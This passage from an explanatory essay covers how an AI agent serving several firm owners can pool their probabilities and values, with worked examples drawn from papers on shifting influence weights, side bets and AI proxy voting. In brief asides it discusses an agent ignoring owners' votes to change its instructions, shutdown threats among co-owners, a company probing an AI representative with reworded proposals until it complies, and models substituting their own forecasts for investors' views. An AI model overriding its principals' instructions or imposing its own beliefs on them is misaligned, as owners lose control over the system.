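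The geometric pool's weakness is that its result depends on how finely the agent divides up the events. In the earlier example with three levels of demand, Ana, Ben and Chloe put the chance of middling demand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If the agent pools all three levels geometrically, the probability of high demand is 0.545, compared with 0.496 if it counts only two levels. With a charge of 12 for the noise, Expand is the better choice only if that probability is above 0.511, so the agent would choose Expand with three levels and Steady with two. The linear pool gives 0.495 in both cases.

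A geometric pool also lets any owner with a positive weight rule out an event by giving it a probability of zero. This is harmful if the owner is merely stubborn, but it helps if the owner knows that the event won't happen. Suppose Dan has learned that demand won't be low and Eva has learned that it won't be high, and each therefore gives middling demand a probability of one half. Together they know that demand will be middling. The geometric pool gives it a probability of 1, while the linear pool stays at one half. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which it says can bind a group to an agreement that the members would all abandon if they pooled their private information.

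Neither method works for every kind of private information. Mongin imagines an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour secret. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 0.1, because the number is even only if the other ball is also white. If both answer 0.1, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even, yet either pool would give 0.1. The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers and revise their own, so an agent should have the owners share what they know before it pools their probabilities.

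### Owners who withhold judgment

So far, each owner has had an exact probability. An owner may instead have a range of probabilities, and may judge one plan to be at least as good as another only if it is at every probability in the range. The group can also have a range, which in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) contains only weighted averages of the members' probabilities. The group's range therefore never goes above the highest probability held by any member or below the lowest.

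Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that the group also shouldn't judge f to be at least as good as g if no member does. They find that this condition leads to a stronger impossibility result than before, even when all members have the same range of probabilities. The group has to adopt the values of a single member unless it counts only members who share one exact probability.

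In their example, two politicians both think that the probability of an event is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give one of them 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the other the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because for each of them the reform has a positive expected value at some probability in that range. The group therefore can't say so either, although the reform gives the two politicians a combined total of −40 whether or not the event happens. This is another case of spurious unanimity, but between people with identical beliefs.

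Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply the principle only where members have the same tastes. The group must then keep at least one weighted average of each combination of the members' probabilities. Suppose Ana's range is 0.4 to 0.7 and Chloe's is 0.2 to 0.3, and both care only about the firm's payoff. Neither judges Expand to be at least as good as Steady. If the agent only had to use averages, it could give Ana all the weight, settle on 0.7 and expand. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, it must also keep a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.3, which is below 4/9, so it can't judge Expand to be at least as good either.

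Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, reach a similar result for people who are unsure what they want. The group must keep a weighted sum for every combination of the members' possible utility functions. For example, Ben might pay between 1 and 5 to prevent the noise, and Chloe between 6 and 12, so together they would pay between 7 and 17. If demand is equally likely to be high or low, Expand gains the owners 10 before counting the noise. An agent that weights everyone's money equally therefore can't tell which plan is better until Ben and Chloe decide how much they would pay.

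A firm can't always wait for that. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) studies a rule for groups of experts who share values but assign different probabilities. If the experts agree, the group follows them. Otherwise, it chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the example firm, the worst case for Expand is Chloe's valuation of 74, so the agent would choose Steady. It would do so even if Chloe owned only 1% of the firm.

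This rule can also lead the agent to regret its plans when news arrives. To prevent this, Bastianello and colleagues add probabilities to the group's set by combining one expert's forecast of the news with another's opinion of what would follow from it. The agent then sticks to its plans, but unanimity is rarer with a larger set, so the agent has to decide by the worst case more often.

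## Letting each owner's influence shift as predictions succeed or fail

The rules so far mostly fix in advance how much each owner counts. If Ana's weight is 40%, it stays at 40% even after she has been wrong about demand ten years in a row. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that owners who disagree about facts may all prefer an agent that gives an owner more influence when events match her predictions and less when they don't. It also proved that an agent must work this way to be Pareto-optimal by the owners' own expectations.

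### A cake of unknown colour

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects

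0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't reproduce this, because any fixed weights leave at least one of Alice and Bob expecting less than 27. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could choose between them based on the colour, but Bob would never get more than half. At exactly 1/3, Alice would never get more than half.

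The robot can carry out the bet if its weights can change. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.5 for each owner and multiplies each weight by the probability that owner gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If each owner had been only 60% sure, giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have split it. Both owners would also have preferred to split it, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

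Like Dan and Eva's bet on demand, this bet appeals to both sides only because they can't both be right. The whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, but splitting it in half would produce a total value of 40.

### The theorem

In the general set-up, the agent makes a series of observations and acts after each one. Each owner has a model of the world, which gives probabilities for the starting situation, the effects of each action, and what the agent will observe. Each owner also has a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete history of the world. Like Ana, Ben and Chloe, the owners know one another's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response. The agent remembers everything, and its policy specifies what it will do after any sequence of events.

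Critch and Russell also assume that the agent can mix policies. It may toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow one policy for good if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. What an owner expects from the mixture is the weighted average of what she expects from the two policies. If we plot every policy by what Alice expects from it and what Bob expects from it, the mixtures fill in the space between the points and leave a shape without dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape is the furthest point in some direction. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore has to maximize

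w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative. E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility according to Alice's beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is Bob's according to Bob's. Conversely, any policy that maximizes this sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

The weights in this sum are fixed, but the owners work it out before the agent has seen anything. Suppose the agent has now made some observations, to which Alice's model gave a probability of P₁ and Bob's a probability of P₂. What the agent does next affects Alice's original expectation only in proportion to P₁, because she thought there was only that much chance of ending up here. The agent should therefore choose the action that maximizes

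w₁P₁ × (Alice's expected utility from here) + w₂P₂ × (Bob's expected utility from here).

P₁ and P₂ are conditional on the agent's actions, so no owner gains influence by predicting what the agent will do. If the owners hold all the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

The proof uses an imaginary coin, flipped before the agent starts. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice thinks and only her utility counts; if tails, the same is true of Bob. The agent can't see how the coin landed, but it can learn about the result from what it observes. An agent that inferred the result by the ordinary rules of probability would make exactly the choices described above.

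Letting the owners' weights shift also makes the agent stick to its plans. The example firm's agent kept the weights fixed, and it abandoned its plan after orders came in weak.

### Influence over the example firm

The theorem doesn't settle which weights to start from. Even an agent that serves only one owner can be Pareto-optimal, though Critch points out in an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), that nobody would expect two nations to agree to such an agent. For a firm, shareholdings are the obvious starting weights. If demand turns out high, the owners' weights become 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Ana, 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 for Ben and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 for Chloe, and the agent rescales them to add up to 1.

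| Owner | Starting weight | Chance of high demand | Weight after high demand | Weight after low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 0.7 | 57% | 24% |
| Ben | 35% | 0.4 | 28% | 42% |
| Chloe | 25% | 0.3 | 15% | 35% |

If only money counts, the agent's first choice is Expand, as under the share-weighted rule, because it hasn't observed anything yet.

The new weights matter most when the owners want different things. Suppose that a year later the agent must choose between a noisy plan and a quiet one, and everyone agrees that the noisy one earns 10 more. Ana, Ben and Chloe want to charge 0, 8.6 and 36 for the noise. With the starting weights, the average charge is 12, so the agent picks the quiet plan. After a year of low demand the average is 16, and it still picks the quiet plan. After a year of high demand the average is only 7.9, so it picks the noisy one. Ana's good sales forecast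 has then given her more say over how much noise the neighbours hear, though she has shown no particular insight into that question.

All three owners would still like the arrangement at the start, because each expects to gain from it. Ana thinks she has a 0.7 chance of getting 57% of the influence and a 0.3 chance of getting 24%, which averages 47%. The same calculation gives 36% for Ben and 29% for Chloe. These averages add up to 112%, so at least one owner will get less influence than expected.

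### Skill and luck

One year's result is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Even if Chloe's estimate of 0.3 is right, there is a 30% chance that demand is high, in which case Ana ends the year with most of the influence.

More years help, but slowly. Suppose each owner's probability stays the same every year, and Ben's 0.4 is right. In a typical run, Ben's weight grows tenfold relative to Ana's in about 12 years. The same growth relative to Chloe's weight takes about a century, because one result a year hardly distinguishes 0.4 from 0.3. There is also a 6% chance that the first three years all have high demand, which would leave Ana with 82% of the influence and Chloe with 4%.

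An agent that watches orders every week will gather evidence faster. But the theorem applies to everything the agent observes, whether or not it is relevant to the business. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base a decision on the answer, but it determines who gets the money. Similarly, an owner of the example firm might gain influence by accurately predicting how much junk mail the firm receives.

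An owner who gives an event a probability of zero loses all her influence if the event happens, and she can't regain it, however accurate her later predictions are.

This happened in an experiment that Desai, Critch and Russell describe in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They built a small agent that follows the theorem and moves around a grid representing a frozen lake, on behalf of two simulated owners with different goals. The optimist believes that every move will succeed, while the pessimist believes that the agent will slip on a fifth of its moves and end up on the wrong square.

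When the lake was not slippery, the agent set off towards the pessimist's goal, then turned towards the optimist's after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplied the pessimist's weight relative to the optimist's by 0.8, for a combined factor of 0.17 after eight moves. When the lake was slippery, the first move went wrong, the optimist's weight dropped to zero, and the agent headed for the pessimist's goal.

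### Owners who want their influence back

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner still expected to get at each step. On the lake without slipping, the pessimist remained hopeful until the agent turned round, when its expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that real owners in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. Some might not even begin it. One referee who reviewed *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for NeurIPS doubted that people would agree to such a deal, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The experiment did not test this, because its owners were simulated.

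In the example firm, this temptation could prevent the deal from being signed. After a year of high demand, Ben and Chloe have 43% of the influence but still hold 60% of the votes, so they will restore the old weights if a majority can change the agent's instructions. After a year of low demand, they have about three quarters of the influence and no reason to change anything. Ana would lose influence when she was wrong without gaining any when she was right, so she should refuse to sign unless the agent will ignore such a vote.

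Critch and Russell accept that the arrangement depends on owners keeping to the contract after they learn whose predictions were better. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that for some AI systems, everyone who shares control should be able to order a shutdown. This might make people more willing to share a system, but it would also let an owner who had lost weight threaten to switch the agent off unless that weight was restored.

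### Reporting false beliefs

Another of the NeurIPS referees thought the rule would stop owners from lying about their beliefs, because influence goes to whoever describes reality best. That is too optimistic. If Chloe reports a probability q of high demand, her weight before rescaling will be 0.25q if demand is high and 0.25(1 − q) if it is low. She believes the chances are 0.3 and 0.7, so she expects

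0.25 × (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)) = 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.4q),

which is largest when q is zero. In other words, she does best to claim that she is certain of whatever she thinks is likelier.

With rescaling, Chloe's best report is slightly less extreme but still false. By reporting 0.09 instead of 0.3, she raises the influence she expects to have after a year from 28.8% to 30.1%. She also changes the first choice from Expand to Steady, her preferred option. But if demand turns out high, she will have 5% of the influence instead of 15%. An owner who expects to share the agent for decades therefore has more reason to be careful, but may still benefit from lying.

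Critch lists this problem as unsolved. Critch and Krueger hope for something like the auctions in which honest bidders never regret their bids.

### Critch's reservations

Critch doesn't recommend the rule, and told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that the theorem is partly a negative result. Fear that countries or companies would race to build their own powerful AI systems if they couldn't agree on how to share one motivated the work. A Pareto-optimal policy gives a shared system the best chance of appealing to everyone. But some people will find it appealing only because they are mistaken, and they will lose influence with every observation the agent makes.

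In Critch's example, a podcast guest agrees to use certain recording software because most such software is safe. The host knows that this software violates users' privacy but says nothing. Both are happy with the plan, but it later harms the guest. An owner with private evidence could similarly exploit the others by keeping quiet and winning bets that increase that owner's influence. Critch would prefer that owners share information first, perhaps in return for a larger starting weight.

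The theorem also assumes that each owner changes her mind only when new evidence arrives, and only as probability theory prescribes, but real people also change their minds by thinking again about evidence they already have. If Ana reconsiders the last boom and drops her forecast to 0.5, the agent has no principled way to decide whether to score her old forecast or her new one.

### Betting money instead of influence

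Owners can also settle their disagreement with money instead of changing the agent's goal. *The theory of syndicates* (Wilson, 1968) studies groups that choose a risky plan together and share its payoff. Members can make their shares depend on events, so that someone who thinks high demand is likely gets more of the payoff if demand is high and less if it isn't.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe do mind risk. Ana would only just accept an even chance of winning 40 or losing 20. Ben's limit is winning 35 or losing 17.5, and Chloe's is winning 25 or losing 12.5. If their caution doesn't depend on how rich they are, the best arrangement is for each to keep the usual percentage of the payoff and for Ana to buy 34.5 claims on high demand, 13.7 from Ben and 20.8 from Chloe. At a price of 0.5 per claim, this trade makes her about 17 richer if demand is high and 17 poorer if it is low. The group can then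 choose plans as a single person would, using the geometric pool of the owners' probabilities, which is 0.496. That person would be cautious enough to value Expand at only 73, so the group chooses Steady.

Economists call contracts like these linear, because each member gets a fixed fraction of the payoff plus an amount that depends only on the event. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result by showing that linear contracts are sufficient, but not always necessary, for a syndicate whose members disagree about facts. They are necessary if the syndicate has to work whatever its members believe. This would probably be desirable for an AI-run firm, since nobody can tell how its owners' opinions will change.

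Side bets of this kind also remove the need to shift influence. The owners keep betting until an extra unit of money in a given event counts the same for each of them, once the agent has multiplied its value by that owner's weight and probability. If demand is high, Ana's weight is larger, but she is also richer and gains less from an extra unit. These effects cancel, so the agent can treat everyone's money alike. Together the owners would pay 12 to prevent the noise, and that is the right charge whether demand is high or low, provided that winning or losing a bet doesn't change what they would pay. Ana therefore makes money from a correct forecast without gaining more influence over the neighbours.

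Betting money also has a practical advantage, because the owners can deposit their stakes with a third party before anyone knows the result. They can't do this with influence as long as a majority can rewrite the agent's instructions. But owners who don't have enough money can bet only influence. Chloe, for example, stands to lose about 10 on her side of the bet, and her whole share of Steady is worth 25.

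### Patient and impatient owners

The best weights can shift over time even when the owners agree about every fact. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose owners differ in patience. In its example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they renovate it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million every year after. Alice values next year's income at two thirds of this year's, and Bob values it at one third. The table gives the present value of all their future income, in millions of dollars.

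| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After 1 year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After 2 years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After 3 years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to renovate now, and Bob never wants to. An agent that maximizes their total utility waits two years. At first, renovating immediately rather than a year later gains Alice 0.67 but loses Bob 1.67, so the agent holds off. But Bob discounts the future more steeply than Alice does, so her weight relative to his doubles every year. After two years, her gain counts for 2.67 against his loss of 1.67, and the agent renovates. Bob might well object, because from then on he would still be better off without the renovation.

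The agent has to remember how many years have passed. If it restarted the calculation each January with equal weights, it would always plan to renovate in two years and never do it. An agent that can't keep count could instead renovate at random, with a probability of one quarter each year. This gives an average total of 13.7, better than never renovating but worse than waiting exactly two years.

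With a counter, the best policy needs no random choices, and the agent can find it in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find out whether an agent without a counter can reach a given total, even with only two owners who always receive the same income. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem stays fast on all cases as they grow.

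The fast method requires the owners to differ enough in patience. In one example, two owners value next year's income at 0.526 and 0.524 of this year's, and the agent has to plan 762 steps ahead before it can settle into a routine. That routine is whatever suits the most patient owner, and the others' preferences only break ties. A less patient owner can get her way only before the routine begins, which can take a very long time when the owners are almost equally patient. Still, this rule eventually gives control to the most patient owner, just as Critch and Russell's gives it to the owner who predicts most accurately.

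### Trials with language models

No published trial seems to have tested an agent built on a language model that shifts its owners' weights according to how accurate their predictions are. Research on agents with several users has mostly concerned fixed priorities. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the agent's goal as a weighted sum of its users' utilities, but they take the weights as given and leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system for governing such agents that gives special status to the core goals of the users with the most authority.

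Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on tasks such as deciding what to do when a chief executive wants to halt a project and an engineer wants to continue it. Gemini 3 Pro was best at choosing which instructions to follow, scoring 97.3 out of 100. Carrying them out was harder when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted.

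A short program could record the owners' forecasts and multiply the weights, without a language model. Getting the forecasts would be harder, because the theorem requires a probability from every owner for every order, email and invoice that the agent might see. The owners could instead choose a few figures that matter to the business, such as quarterly sales, and let only those change the weights. They would miss out on some bets they might have liked, but nobody would gain influence by predicting things that don't matter to the business, such as which junk mail it receives.

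## Having AI models infer what the owners want

So far the owners have had to tell the agent a great deal, including their forecasts, what each plan is worth to them and how much they would charge for noise. An AI model could instead try to infer this, either from the firm's past decisions or from what it can learn about each owner separately.

### Working backwards from decisions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score for its actions and learns which ones score best. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of situations and actions, without scores, and looks for the scoring rule that fits them best. *The QLBS Q-Learner Goes NuQLear* (2018), which applies the method to finance, notes that the inverse problem is usually harder and that the recorded actions may have been poor or erratic.

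Suppose the example firm turned down a noisy plan that would have earned 5 more than a quiet one, and later accepted a noisy plan that earned 15 more. If its manager was consistent, she acted as if avoiding the noise was worth between 5 and 15. A decision about a noisy plan that earned 10 more than a quiet one would halve that range.

Few managers are so consistent, so economists usually assume that something the researcher can't see also affects each choice a little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that economic methods based on this assumption solve the same class of problem as a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning. If the manager accepts noisy plans half the time when they earn 12 more, the best estimate of her charge is 12. Her inconsistency helps because her acceptance rate gives a single figure, while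 a few consistent choices would give only a range.

### Two versions of Chloe

A record of a manager's choices reflects both her values and her beliefs about the facts. If she chose Steady over Expand, she may have put the chance of high demand at 0.4 and not minded the noise. Or she may have put the chance at 0.7 and considered the noise as bad as losing more than 46 in profit. Her choices between noisy and quiet plans with certain profits would show how much she minded the noise, and her risky choices would then show what chance she gave high demand, but only if her forecast stayed the same across those choices. A firm can easily avoid this problem by writing down its forecast each time it decides.

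Another ambiguity remains however many decisions the firm has on record. Chloe puts the chance of high demand at 0.3 and values money equally whatever happens. Imagine a second Chloe who puts the chance at 0.5, but for whom money is worth 7/3 as much when demand is low, perhaps because the same slump would cost her her job. For the second Chloe, money in the two events counts in the ratio

0.5 × 1 : 0.5 × 7/3 = 3 : 7,

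which is the same as for the first. The two would therefore make the same choice between any two plans whose payoffs depend only on demand. Watching them react to news doesn't help either, because if they agree on what the news means, it changes both ratios by the same factor.

The difference matters when the agent has a better forecast than Chloe's. Suppose a forecaster that everyone trusts puts the chance of high demand at 0.6. The first Chloe now values Expand at 128 and wants it. The second weights money at 0.6 under high demand and 0.93 under low demand, so she scores Expand at 139 and Steady at 153 and still wants Steady. An agent that knows only Chloe's past choices can't tell whether choosing Expand would correct her mistake or ignore her wishes.

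### The corporate recovery theorem

Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner (2025), in *AI in Corporate Governance*, trained a machine on a large dataset of firms' investment and financing decisions. Their corporate recovery theorem establishes when a machine can recover a firm's objective from such decisions. Any such theorem has to exclude ambiguities like the one about Chloe. It must also exclude trivial answers, since a goal that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour.

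Most of the standard economic models that were tested could not explain the data. The reason given is that the machine learns from managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is the full cost to a firm of tying up another unit of money, including the returns it gives up elsewhere. If the true cost is 10% a year but managers act as if it were 7%, they will approve a project that returns 8%, and so will an agent that has learned its goal from them. Schürhoff summarizes the consequences as over-investment and under-exploration, meaning that managers put too much money into projects and try too few unfamiliar options.

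The bias persisted when Nikolov and colleagues accounted for financial frictions (such as difficulty in borrowing), intangible assets, behavioural factors, and environmental and social concerns, which makes several innocent explanations less likely. But the abstract for Schürhoff's (2025) September presentation of the work said that investment understates the cost "relative to theoretical benchmarks". This qualification is important because 7% counts as an error only when compared with the 10%, which comes from a theory of what capital should cost and not from the record of decisions.

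A manager might act as if capital were cheap because she is too optimistic about her projects, because she enjoys running a bigger firm, or because the owners told her they wanted growth. The agent should correct for her optimism, refuse to copy her preference for a bigger firm, and respect the owners' wish for growth. Nikolov and colleagues measure how closely managers' decisions align with shareholder value and show how to remove the bias. But an agent that corrects every departure from shareholder value has taken its goal from theory instead of inferring it, so it could have been told to maximize market value from the start.

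### Whose goal the record contains

Past decisions also reflect how the owners settled their disputes. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had always voted on plans that differed only in how much they depended on high demand, Ben would have been in the majority every time. A machine would then recover Ben's goal and learn very little about Ana's or Chloe's.

If the owners had voted on Steady, Expand and Discount in pairs, no goal would fit the results, because the votes would form a cycle and no scoring rule can reproduce one. An AI model using a method that allows for random errors would probably infer that the firm has almost no preference among the three, even though each owner has a clear favourite.

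*The Shared Cost of Pursuing Shareholder Value* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2021) proposes a framework for inferring shareholders' preferences, which are closer to what the agent needs than managers' preferences.

Another option is for the AI model to learn only the facts from past decisions and for the owners to supply the goal. In *AlphaManager*, by Campello, Cong and Zhou, one part of the system uses records from 1976 to 2023 to predict how a firm will develop after a given decision. A second part recommends the decisions that best serve a chosen goal, such as firm value. An extension uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what managers were trying to achieve.

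This still depends on managers having tried different things. If they had always made the best decision, the data wouldn't show how much worse the alternatives were. Likewise, the records of a firm that has always chosen Steady contain little about what would happen if it expanded.

### A voting model for every investor

If a model learns about each owner separately, the data still includes the wishes of owners who are outvoted. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every investor in a mutual fund have a language model that votes on her behalf.

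Having AI models infer what investors want is meant to solve the problem that few investors use the voting choices fund companies already offer. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2% of eligible individual investors opted in. Zingales, Hart and Landemore have instead suggested that about 150 randomly chosen investors meet, discuss the issues and write guidelines for the fund's managers. Their discussion might improve the decisions, but the people who agree to attend may not be typical, and millions of other investors would have no part in it.

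Under Fulay and colleagues' proposal, an investor answers questions about her background and opinions, including open-ended ones about her reasons, and updates her answers from time to time. For each shareholder proposal, the model estimates the probability that she would support it. It can do this from a prompt that contains her answers, or after fine-tuning, which here means further training on individual people's choices. The fund then calculates

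v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ,

where v₁ is the first investor's share of the fund's money and π₁ is her estimated probability of support. It can cast all its votes with the majority or divide them in proportion. Each investor gets a notice of how her model voted and why, and can correct it.

The fund can also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can change the result. Suppose a model estimates that Ana would vote for Expand with probability 0.95, Ben with 0.45 and Chloe with 0.1. The unrounded sum is 0.56, so Expand wins. With rounding, only Ana counts as a supporter, and Expand loses with 40%. The case for rounding is that these probabilities measure how unsure the model is about a vote, not how much the owner cares. Ben may be certain of his opinion but have told the model very little. Without rounding, an owner whom the model can't predict at all gets 0.5 and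 has no effect on which side wins.

### How well models predict votes

Fulay and colleagues haven't tested their proposal and rely on earlier research. They report that Small and colleagues (2023) gave language models a person's votes on some policy statements and had them predict that person's votes on others. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated, so when the models gave a 70% chance of support, people supported the statement about 70% of the time. Park and colleagues (2024) found that using long interviews made predictions of people's survey answers more accurate and less biased. When models have less personal information, they can predict majority groups better than minorities, and they sometimes caricature the people they imitate.

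Current models may well do better than the ones tested in these studies. But the studies cover policy opinions and survey answers, and someone who supports clean energy in a survey may vote differently when clean energy reduces the value of her savings. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting investors' real votes on existing shareholder proposals and checking the models against them, which would provide much better evidence.

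The effect of errors depends on how many owners there are and which way the errors go. Suppose a model predicts each vote correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. Ben and Chloe's votes should make Steady beat Expand, but the predicted votes would give the wrong result about 30% of the time. In a fund with thousands of investors who hold the same opinions in the same proportions, the errors would largely cancel out, and Steady would win with about 56% of the vote instead of 60%.

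Uneven errors don't cancel out. If the model is right about 90% of Expand's supporters but only 70% of Steady's, the predicted vote for Steady is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46,

and Expand wins, even though the model is right about 78% of the investors. More investors wouldn't help. The fund would have to check the model's accuracy separately for people with different views.

In a firm with three owners, it makes sense for an AI agent to ask the owners directly about large decisions and to predict their answers on decisions too small to justify interrupting them. The agent may make hundreds of these small decisions in a week.

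### Voting as a better-informed owner would

Fulay and colleagues hope the models will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. They take this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

This is appealing for an investor who has never read the proposal she is voting on, but much less helpful for Chloe, who has studied demand and still disagrees with Ana. Chloe's AI representative could predict that she would vote for Expand "if she knew more", but only by assuming that a better-informed person would expect high demand, which is the point in dispute. It would then be casting Chloe's vote based on its own demand forecast instead of hers.

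Fulay and colleagues see some of this danger and want researchers to find ways to model such preferences without imposing a single correct answer. They suggest showing the prediction to the investor so that she can accept or reject it. That helps, but the explanation that comes with the prediction might also persuade her to agree with it.

### Responsibility for the votes

Fulay and colleagues say it is legally unclear who is responsible when a model misrepresents an investor. They also worry that investors will stop paying attention and gradually lose the ability to judge what their models do. That objection is weaker here than in national politics, because most small investors currently don't vote. A model that alerts them to an unexpected vote might even make them more involved.

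*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that on December 2 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance that lets firms running index funds and similar products stop voting, abstain, or use mirror or pass-through voting. In mirror voting, a fund copies the proportions in which other shareholders vote. In pass-through voting, it lets its investors decide, and AI representatives would automate that decision.

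The firms are still responsible for what they do with the votes. This holds even when they use proxy advisory firms, which sell voting recommendations, Paul Atkins said, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). If the same principle applies to software, a fund that adopts AI representatives will have to answer for their mistakes. Atkins also urged investment advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice. A language model that voted for millions of people could become such a source, even if each person had given it different instructions, because its errors would tend to push their votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues compare a similar risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders that behaved alike made a fall in share prices worse.

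They also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too generous. A company that knew which model its investors used could test different wordings of a proposal on that model until it found one the model would support.

### Delegated votes at Uniswap

Holders of the UNI token govern Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and can vote themselves or delegate their votes to any other account. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied accounts that were among the five largest voters in at least one vote between September 2020 and April 2022. Holders considered 48 proposals in that time, and support from the top five voters was usually enough to pass one.

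Accounts with 1% more votes from their own tokens received about 1.6% fewer from other people, even though they had more of their own money at stake. Accounts that had submitted proposals received about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that hadn't, mainly because of proposals that passed, which suggests that token holders reward delegates who get things done.

Connections to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Uniswap, had a much larger effect. Its affiliates received at least 2,689 times as many delegated votes as other accounts. The figure is probably so large because many accounts received almost none. In eleven final-stage votes that the firm took part in, its affiliates voted against it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that votes were spread across many delegates for appearance, while the firm kept tight control.

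Investors who used AI representatives might have a similar problem if one company supplied all the models and had an interest in the results. The problem would be harder to detect because each model would appear to represent a different person. The investors could reduce the risk by choosing their own models and having someone compare a sample of the votes with what the investors say they want.

Uniswap delegates can also keep an owner's votes after she sells her tokens, until the buyer claims them. A model trained on Chloe's opinions should lose its vote on the day she sells her shares.

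### Prompting and fine-tuning an AI manager

Knowing what the owners want is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski tested how closely a language model follows a set of trade-offs among shareholders, employees, consumers and society. They describe the model's departures from those trade-offs as a new form of Jensen and Meckling's residual loss, caused by imprecision in giving the agent its values rather than by the agent's self-interest.

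In their simulated firm, the manager decides how much to produce, what wage to pay, and how much to spend on benefits to society. The model saw 1,000 situations, each with two to five options and the consequences of every option for all four groups. Foster and Rawski then estimated which weights best explained its choices, using the formula

(θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ).

W₁ is the gain to the first group and θ₁ is the weight on that gain. The number ρ controls how much an uneven result counts against an option. For example, if two groups have equal weights and ρ is 1, giving 100 to one group and nothing to the other scores 50, the same as giving 50 to each. If ρ is 0.5, the uneven split scores 25.

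They tried the model without guidance, then with a prompt that described the firm's industry, type and strategy. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy for each type of firm on 10,000 situations, using pairs of answers, one arguing for the best option under the target weights and the other for a different option. The last column of the table is the weight that would have to move between groups to match the target.

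| Firm and method | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society | Misplaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | – |
| For-profit, target | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For-profit, prompted | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
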